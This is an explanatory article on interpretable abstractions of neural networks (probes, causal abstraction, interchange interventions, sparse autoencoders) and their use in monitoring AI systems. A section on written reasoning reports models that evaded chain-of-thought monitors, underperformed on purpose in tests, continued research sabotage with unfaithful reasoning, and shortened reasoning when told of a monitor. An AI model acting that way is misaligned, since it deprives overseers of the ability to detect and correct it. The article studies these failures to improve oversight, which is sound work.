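# Using interpretable abstractions of a network's computation to design and monitor AI systems

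## What an interpretable abstraction of a network is

An interpretable abstraction of a neural network is a simplified description, in terms a person can understand, of what the network computes internally. It may be a short algorithm, a diagram, a list of concepts or a plain sentence. Researchers need such descriptions because nobody wrote the network's program by hand. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Language models like OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude are trained this way. Their developers know every weight exactly but in most cases still cannot identify the ones that store a given fact or produce a given answer. On the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic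 publishes its research on the problem, its interpretability team says of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Developers use interpretable abstractions to monitor running AI systems for misbehaviour and to decide how to train or build the next ones.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a vector, a list of numbers, in a table it learned in training. The text becomes a sequence of these vectors, each with thousands of entries in a large model.

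These vectors then go through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer typically does two things. An operation called attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up which noun "it" stands for. After that, a bank of neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern in the vector, works on every position separately. Neither step wipes out what was there before. Each adds its result:

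new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, passes through the network at each position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic's thread, likens it to a memory that all the layers share. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds enough information to predict the next token. The network multiplies this final vector by a fixed grid of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The system writes text by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the text and running the network again.

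An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one token position. Anyone with access to the model can print its activations, but the printout is useless to a human reader, partly because it is so long. A model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers produces 640,000 numbers for every token it processes.

The larger problem is that the numbers have no labels. Training rewards good predictions and does not require the 4,012th entry of a vector to represent anything in particular. If an engineer rotated the axes of the residual stream and adjusted all the weights that read from it or write to it to match, the numbers in the activations would be entirely different, but in most designs the network would still give the same output for every text. A concept therefore need not correspond to any single entry. More often it corresponds to a direction in activation space along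 which the network represents the concept more or less strongly, and that direction can involve thousands of entries.

### What a readable description leaves out

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a way to label the neurons in GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The network's input and output are easy to interpret, since the input is the colour of each pixel and the output is a set of category names with probabilities. The neurons in the layers between are identified only by index numbers. The researchers paired each neuron with an image that a computer had optimised to make the neuron respond strongly, and many of these images looked like something familiar, such as a floppy ear or a dog's snout.

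Turning the images into words lost information. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it. The label "floppy ear" doesn't distinguish between them. People have no ready word for some patterns, such as the column of glittering light where the sun strikes rippling water, and other patterns may match no human concept.

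An abstraction that kept every detail would not help either. A single photograph activates tens of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect, so the researchers sorted them into a few groups and had to choose what information to keep. A grouping can preserve what the network detected, what would change its behaviour, or what caused the behaviour being explained. It can also balance the three, but preserving one better generally means preserving the others less well. Descriptions of language models are similar, in that each kind suits some purpose and leaves out what that purpose does not need.

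The main kinds are easiest to see side by side on one case. Take a language model that must complete the text "The currency of the country where Kyoto lies is the", and that correctly produces "yen". A researcher might describe what happened inside it in any of these forms:

- An algorithm is a series of steps: find the country that the city belongs to, then find that country's currency.
- A set of features lists the recognisable concepts that are active, here perhaps Japan, cities and money, each tied to a direction or a neuron.
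- A circuit adds the connections, so that the feature for Kyoto activates the one for Japan, which together with the feature for money raises the score of "yen".
- A word list gives the vocabulary items that an activation most disposes the model to produce, now or later in the text, for instance "Japan" and "Japanese".
- A sentence, which a second model writes after receiving the activation, might read "the text asks for the currency of Japan".
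- A probe score is one number from a small classifier, say 0.97 for "this text concerns Asia".

The probe score contains no information about how the model arrived at "yen", whereas the algorithm is meant to describe the whole process. Either can be wrong, but about different things, so a test that supports the probe score may not support the algorithm.

### Encoding, using and completeness

The weakest claim one can make in describing a network is that it encodes some piece of information, meaning that someone could work out the information from the activation. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, so that changing it inside the activation changes the output. The strongest claim is that the description is complete, meaning that nothing outside it affects the behaviour in question.

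A toy network shows the difference between encoding information and using it. Its activation has two coordinates, (a, b), and its output is 3a. The coordinate b is 1 if the text is French and 0 if not. A probe that outputs b identifies French texts without error, so the network encodes the language. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing the activation and observing the output.

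| Activation | Change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | none; the text is French | 6 |
| (2, 0) | b set from 1 to 0 | 6 |
| (5, 1) | a set from 2 to 5 | 15 |

Changing b does not affect the output, so even a perfect probe for b has found information that plays no part in producing it. Improving the probe's accuracy could not have revealed this. Real networks have many opportunities to carry such unused information, because a quantity that another task needs, or that is a byproduct of another calculation, stays in the residual stream whether or not the task under study uses it.

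Probes are harder to interpret when features are correlated in the data. Suppose that in every text the researcher has collected, a = 2 if the text is French and a = 0 otherwise. The output is then 6 for French texts and 0 for all others, so the language appears to determine it. Two probes now identify French perfectly, one that reports b and one that reports a/2, and training on labelled examples could produce either. Ablating the first probe's direction, which means removing it from the activation, leaves the output for French texts at 6. Ablating the second probe's direction changes the output to 0, and the researcher may conclude that the network responds to French, when it responds to a and would do so in any language. The intervention shows that the direction affects the output, but the researcher can only test whether the direction is labelled correctly by using texts in which a and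 the language vary independently.

In this network, "the output is three times a" is a faithful description because a is what produces the output. It is also complete. If the output were 3a + b, "the output rises with a" would still be faithful, but it would leave out b. Holding a fixed and varying everything else would reveal the omission.

That check is reliable only for the range of texts it covers. If a third coordinate, c, also feeds the output but stays at zero unless a rare phrase appears, "three times a" will pass every test on texts without the phrase and fail when the phrase appears. Calling a description complete is a claim about everything it omits, so researchers can support that claim for a stated behaviour on a stated range of inputs, but rarely beyond that. The standard tool for testing descriptions of whole algorithms is the interchange intervention, which copies part of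 an activation from one run of the network into another.

### What monitoring and design require

Now suppose b records whether a model is about to break a rule, but a, not b, causes the rule-breaking, and the two are positively correlated.

Encoding can be enough for a monitor. Although b causes nothing, an alarm on b goes off at the right moments as long as the link between a and b holds on the texts the system processes in use. A low b is harder to interpret than an alarm. An operator who takes it as evidence that all is well assumes that every route to rule-breaking shows up in b, which is close to a claim of completeness.

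Design requires more information from the start than monitoring does. If a developer penalises b during training, the training procedure can satisfy the penalty by suppressing b and leaving a unchanged. The model then keeps breaking rules, and the monitor can no longer detect this. To change what a model does, the developer needs a description of what the model uses and some idea of what else depends on the same direction, since changing it may alter other behaviour unintentionally.

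### Written reasoning has become less informative

For a few years, developers could learn about a model's computation from a more convenient source than its activations. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this "a boon for AI safety researchers". The chain of thought is part of the computation, because each written token goes back into the network as input and later steps can build on it. But it never contained the whole computation, because what happens in the layers between one token and the next appears in the text only if the model writes it down.

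*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended investing in monitors that read a model's chain of thought and warned that this opportunity might be fragile. In early measurements reported in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only a model's actions, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* added another reason for confidence, because a model with little control over what it writes in its reasoning will find it hard to leave anything out.

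The confidence lasted only until September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that the new model had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that, in one of the card's evaluations, merely telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain why Astra was harder to monitor, because the card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, says this was true at most output lengths.

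How alarming this is depends on the test conditions. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces the part of the card that separates ordinary conditions from adversarial ones, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from the adversarial conditions. It also found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and infers from this that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write out its steps on harder ones.

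OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. If the flags depended on chains of thought, this is weaker evidence of better alignment, because a model that writes down less incriminating material would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

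There is weaker evidence of a similar drift in Anthropic's models. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, took over a task after small acts of research sabotage had already occurred. The later of two versions continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When it did, its outputs were much more likely than theirs to be unfaithful to its written reasoning. The system card *Claude Fable 5* calls the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models.

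Developers may cause some of the damage themselves by training on the reasoning text, which creates the same problem as penalising b. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that doing this accidentally can make the text misleading, and that later models may partly inherit the habit if developers start their training with such text.

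Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and models often leave it unwritten. Anthropic found significant rates of it in Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always put it into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company looked for it in the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak or that the awareness is not connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means that the tools' readouts of the model's activations connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

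The scale comes close to distinguishing awareness that the model uses from awareness it only encodes. But the judge only looks for a connection in the readouts, and showing use would require changing the awareness and seeing the choice change with it. The 43% also includes awareness that the model stated openly, so it doesn't measure how much the chain of thought conceals. Finally, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness shifts the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

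## Testing whether a network implements a high-level algorithm

An algorithm is the most demanding kind of description to test. If a model completes the sentence about Kyoto by first identifying the country, some quantity inside the network must represent that country, and changing its value from Japan to Mexico should change the output from "yen" to "peso". Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a network implements an algorithm, and it includes an experiment for testing whether a particular network does.

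The theory began outside AI. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to a 2017 paper on causal models whose motivating example was heart disease. Experiments appeared to show that raising a patient's total cholesterol could both increase and decrease the risk of heart disease. The results conflicted because total cholesterol combines HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one rises. A simplified model of a system is sound only if interventions described in its terms have definite results. A label for part of a neural network can fail in the same way if it covers two things that affect the output differently.

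### Intervening and abstracting in either order

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from the others. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule and fixing its value. An algorithm is a causal model in this sense, and so is a neural network, whose variables are the numbers in its activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the question of which algorithm a network implements as a comparison of two causal models, a small "high-level" one for the algorithm and a very large "low-level" one for the network.

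*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) connects a network to a high-level algorithm through an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable its own group of network variables and a function that converts the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. The groups cannot overlap, and the high-level description omits network variables outside them. The paper shows that any alignment can be broken down into dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values, for example by treating every activation above a threshold as "true".

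The alignment must then satisfy an equation. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, b an input and i an intervention on the network. Write τ for the function that translates a state of the whole network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω for the function that translates interventions. The requirement is

τ(N with i, run on b) = A with ω(i), run on b

On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and then abstracts the result. On the right, the researcher abstracts first and then intervenes on the algorithm. If both orders give the same result for every input and every intervention that ω can translate, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The emphasis on intervention reflects the view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that explaining something computationally means explaining it causally, by answering questions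 about what would have happened if things had been different.

Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* for formalising abstractions of computations applies a similar condition to the steps of any computation, whether a neural network or an ordinary program. An abstraction is a function that discards part of the computation's memory. Taking one step and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then taking one simplified step. Jenner points out that the full computation meets this condition perfectly, as does an abstraction with a single state that records nothing, though neither is useful. The agenda therefore adds that a good abstraction should be as small as possible and should help predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about. Jenner concedes that these two demands are vague and that much of the difficulty lies in making them precise.

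### Swapping part of one run into another

The equation does not specify which interventions to try. Setting activations to arbitrary values is a poor choice, because the network might never produce those values itself and nobody could say what they should mean. Geiger and colleagues instead take the values from another run. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input (the source), save the activation at a chosen location, and paste it into a run on a second input (the base).

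Their example is a network that adds three digits, X, Y and Z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = X + Y and then S + Z, and that a particular location, L, holds S. With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 6), the test goes as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the source. S is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but with S fixed at 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, whereas the untouched base would have given 6.
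3. Run the network on the source and save the activation at L.
4. Run the network on the base, paste in the saved activation at L, and let the later layers finish.

The hypothesis passes if the network also outputs 12. One swap settles little, though, and this one settles less than it seems to. Suppose L actually holds Y + Z and the network adds X afterwards. Pasting in the source's Y + Z then gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. A different source, (4, 9, 5), separates the possibilities:

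| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 16 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 15 |
| X + Z | 12 | 11 |
| X alone | 9 | 9 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 18 |
| nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

If the network gives the X + Y answer for every pair of inputs, L has the same role in the network as S has in the algorithm. Even if L also encodes Z, this result would show that the network does not use that encoding. To confirm that the network implements the whole algorithm, a researcher would also have to find where it stores Z until it is needed and test that location in the same way.

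With three digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them, so researchers usually try a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's ÷ all swaps tried

The score needs a baseline. If a task has only two possible answers, an alignment with no merit at all can score about 50%.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained many quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves the task by comparing matching phrases and combining the results up a tree. On the hardest version of the test, BERT scored 88% and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46%. Using swaps, they found that BERT partly followed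 the algorithm and the LSTM did not, which may explain the gap in scores.

### Learning which direction to swap

Swapping whole neurons works only if the network keeps each variable in neurons of its own. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small network that does not. Its input is two bits, A and B, and its output is "true" if both are 1. Two neurons carry the bits, but in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees, so that each neuron's value mixes A with B:

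| A, B | Activation |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | (0.34, 0.94) |
| 1, 0 | (0.94, −0.34) |
| 1, 1 | (1.28, 0.60) |

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, we replace the base's value of A with the source's. In the algorithm both bits are now 1, so the output should be "true". Copying the first neuron's activation from the source gives (0.94, 0.94), which matches no row of the table, and the network outputs "false". The swap has to be made along the direction that represents A in the network, which is (0.94, −0.34). The base's coordinate along this direction is 0 and the source's is 1, so the swap adds the direction once, changing (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). This is the activation for two 1s, and the network outputs "true".

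In general, for a direction r of length 1,

new activation = base + (r · source − r · base) × r

where the dot product r · source gives the source activation's coordinate along r. Everything at right angles to r keeps its value from the base.

In a trained network, nobody knows r in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for learning it. The search starts from a guess at the direction, or at a set of perpendicular directions if the variable needs more than one. It performs swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on swaps that were not used in the search. A related method, from *Inducing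 Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), instead trains the network itself until its outputs after swaps match those of a chosen algorithm.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave the early demonstration on a large model, using Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters (weights). The task was simple numerical reasoning about prices. According to Zhang, the researchers replaced some brute-force steps of the search with learnable ones so that it would run on a model of that size. They found directions in Alpaca's activations that matched true-or-false variables in a simple algorithm, and the match held when the inputs and surrounding text changed. The study showed that the search scales, though the task was tiny compared with the range of things Alpaca could do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to a Llama model, one of Meta's open-weight language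 models, and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

### When an algorithm fits only some of the inputs

Most real searches end with an accuracy between chance and 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a score of 70% would mean that the algorithm is mostly right or that it is a misleading account of a network that does something else.

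They studied the same addition task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (X, Y and Z) without error. In each layer, they searched for directions that held one of the numbers, the sum of any two, or the sum of all three. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were separate. By layer 11, only the full sum was left. Between those layers, every nontrivial hypothesis was partly accurate. Among the pairs, X + Y did best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X when it processes Y, but not to Z. The hypothesis that a location holds X + Y + Z passed perfectly at all layers, but it is trivial because it only requires the location to contain enough information to determine the answer, however the network computes it.

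They propose using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs. A combined model might describe the network as holding X + Y for some inputs and Y alone for others, and use the trivial hypothesis for the rest. To build one, they record how well each simple model predicts the results of swaps between every pair of inputs. They then set a required accuracy and, for each simple model, add inputs in order of how often their swaps succeed, stopping before the accuracy falls below the requirement. The model that covers the most inputs keeps them, and they repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. The "strength" of the description is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model.

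The gain from combining models was clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the part in brackets and then negate it, or push the outer "not" inwards to get "X or not Y". With a required accuracy of 100%, single models covered at most half of the 64 possible inputs, whereas one combination covered 75% and another 88%. With a required accuracy of 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining them made no difference.

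Because the procedure chooses inputs by their measured success, a combined model's accuracy is guaranteed, and only its strength is a finding. The procedure also produces only a list of inputs, without a rule that predicts which algorithm the network will use on a new one. A monitor constantly has to deal with new inputs, so such a list would be of little help until someone found the rule behind it.

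### A map flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a variable lies along straight directions. But there is growing evidence that networks represent some variables non-linearly, so it seems natural to let the search use non-linear maps too. The definition of causal abstraction permits this as long as the map is reversible, so that altered coordinates can be converted back into an activation and put into the network.

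Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom empties the test of content. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is, and the network must have enough neurons to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order. The network must solve the task. Two more assumptions show most clearly why the theorem holds:

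- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.

Given the first of these, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activation, compute S or any other variable from it, and put the result in the coordinate reserved for that variable. Given the second, the reverse map can turn altered coordinates into an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network only to produce the output.

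The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so the researchers also checked whether one could be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on texts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched models whose weights were still random with 100% accuracy. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet a map with eight layers gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training began. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only once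 training was complete.

In a further experiment, the test texts contained none of the names used to fit the curved map, and accuracy collapsed. The map had evidently learned something about particular names. This is encouraging because it suggests that a well-designed test can expose an empty match, but the usual test on unseen texts with familiar names had not exposed this one.

Linear maps are therefore safer, but they miss whatever the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers faced the same problem with probes some years earlier, when they realized that a complex probe could learn a property by itself and so reveal little about the network.

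### Straight directions can mislead too

The toy network with activation (a, b) and output 3a, where b marks French texts, shows that even a linear search can go wrong. Suppose the search picks the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes. Swapping the component along this direction from a French source, (2, 1), into a non-French base, (2, 0), gives (2.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 6 to 7.5. The output changes because the swap adds half the difference in b to a, which the network itself never does. The result therefore makes the output appear to depend on the language when it doesn't.

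Makelov and colleagues raised a problem of this kind in 2023, which they called an "interpretability illusion". Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise it as a combination of two directions. The first separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it does not vary across real inputs but would change the output if its value changed. A swap along a line between the two uses the information in the first to change the value of the second. Makelov and colleagues concluded that an explanation based on such a swap misrepresents the network.

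The illusion depends on using a direction that later layers of the network ignore. Wu and colleagues, who had helped to develop distributed alignment search, replied that this does not in itself make an explanation wrong, because a variable that the network uses may lie along a direction that overlaps with an ignored one. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), they also argued that explanations found by the search still allow people to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. The first argument is a fair reason not to reject a direction just because later layers ignore part of it. The second does not address whether the explanation is right, because people can control a model effectively through a direction that plays no part in how the model works when nobody intervenes.

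Sutter and colleagues returned to the dispute in November 2026 and showed that the problem can arise without dormant directions. They define a parasite feature as a false match between a direction that separates the inputs and a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. The network may regularly use both directions for other purposes. In their first example, which is deliberately absurd, they found a linear map for Pythia-1b under which swapping in a feminine subject pushed the model towards plural verbs. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number and not its gender, and Pythia-1b handles English agreement well.

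They also prove that such maps must exist under conditions that many networks probably meet. One direction has to separate the inputs cleanly into two groups, another has to control the output, and the groups have to be tight enough relative to the gap between the two kinds of output. A linear map can then align the difference between the groups with the direction that controls the output, and amplify it until the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers maps that only rotate the activation and cannot amplify, which distributed alignment search normally uses. In the experiments, rotations alone had some effect but did not fit consistently. Adding a general linear map on just two of the coordinates was enough.

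The second example matters more than the first, because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of a verb. It concerns two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a published benchmark had suggested that the model might use a "carry the one" variable. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with the slightly extended linear map, and a researcher relying only on interchange intervention accuracy would have concluded that the model has a carry variable at that location.

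Two further checks gave evidence that the model does not use the carry variable. When the researchers moved activations within the two-dimensional space that the map had found, the presence of a carry varied along one diagonal and the effect on the output varied along the perpendicular one. For subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, the two directions lined up. The researchers then ablated the whole two-dimensional space. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% (± 0.13) when they ablated random spaces of the same size. The model can evidently add almost as well without the supposed carry variable. However, the drop is larger than the random ablations would predict, and the researchers acknowledge that models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the ablation is strong evidence but not proof. The parasitic reading is more plausible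 because, in a related experiment, the researchers could use the same carry signal to find maps that shifted the answer by amounts other than ten, which addition does not need.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Even if a match is not an illusion of this kind, other matches may fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues looked for them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, for instance as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X".

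They tested two candidate algorithms against every group of neurons and found 159 alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. The other common strategy, which is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, also failed to single out one explanation. They found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in all. Most of these explanations contradict one another, because they attribute different steps to the network or place the same step in different neurons.

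Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

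These networks are very different from a language model, and Méloux and colleagues say that the problem might not carry over to one, but that anyone who believes this should show why it would disappear. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, which is some evidence that the problem persists. However, two features of the small experiments probably inflate the counts. A function of two bits has only four possible inputs, so few swaps are available to tell hypotheses apart, much as the source (4, 5, 6) did not distinguish X + Y from Y + Z. Training on a single simple function also leaves most of a network free to duplicate work.

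### Restrictions that give the claim content

An accuracy of 95% is informative only if most wrong hypotheses would have scored much lower. The obvious way to make this so is to limit the map before the search begins. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. Their experiments also suggest, as a simple control, repeating the search on the same network with random weights. If the algorithm fits equally well there, the fit does not depend on what the network has learned.

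Limiting the size of a linear map may also help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows several alignments between the same two causal models, and works with linear maps that cannot make a vector longer. The general proof about parasite features relies on amplifying a small difference, which such a limit would restrict. The limit would not rule out parasites completely, because a rotation amplifies nothing but can still produce one if the activations happen to lie in the right places.

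The remaining safeguards concern the test itself. Swaps should include inputs that differ from the training examples in the relevant respect, such as new names, and pairs of inputs for which rival algorithms give different answers. Ablation tests whether the network needs the variable. For a proposed carry variable, a researcher can also check whether the network's unmodified activations for additions with a carry lie in the part of the space that produces carried answers, as they should if the network uses the variable to get those answers.

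No restriction on the map guarantees a unique explanation. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity identified a single best explanation, and one extra neuron would be an odd reason to dismiss an entirely different algorithm. They see more promise in a requirement of the original theory that interchange intervention accuracy does not enforce. A full causal abstraction must account for every state of the network, including the parts that the description leaves out, and a researcher who excludes a component must show that leaving it out makes no difference to the behaviour.

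## Describing a network by its features, neurons and circuits

A researcher must propose an algorithm before running an interchange intervention, and nobody has one to propose for most of what a language model does. Researchers can instead divide the network's activations into units small enough to label and trace how the units affect one another, hoping to find a procedure they recognise. Most of them switched from neurons to learned features as the unit in about 2023, and some switched back to neurons in 2026.

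### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

A neuron in a transformer computes a single number from the vector at one position, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as the floppy-ear detectors in the image model GoogLeNet, but others respond to several unrelated ones. Another GoogLeNet neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and because of them, labelling each neuron with one concept would not give an accurate list of the network's parts. An alarm attached to a polysemantic neuron would be of little use, because an operator could not tell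 which kind of input had set it off.

The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons have to carry three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Discarding the negative values recovers A exactly. If A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each is recovered at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is plausible for language, since features for topics such as HTTP or Korean would be inactive in most sentences.

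Lack of space may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a network that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the token for A correctly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it produces the neuron that fires for both. The team stopped trying to build networks whose neurons each represent one feature and turned to decomposing ordinary networks, although researchers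 have since returned to the first approach with weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

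x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction. The encoder reads feature i along the direction eᵢ, and the decoder writes it along dᵢ, which has length 1. The offsets b and cᵢ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. There are usually more features than entries in x. Training adjusts everything to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild x from its features in many ways, most of them uninterpretable. Many newer autoencoders, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features (for example, k = 64).

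Suppose an activation has three entries, (2.3, 1.1, 1.5), and an autoencoder has four features. For simplicity, suppose also that b is zero, every cᵢ is −0.5, and the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature.

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with activation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2.5 | 2 |
| money | (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| travel | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
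| sport | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.02 | 0 |

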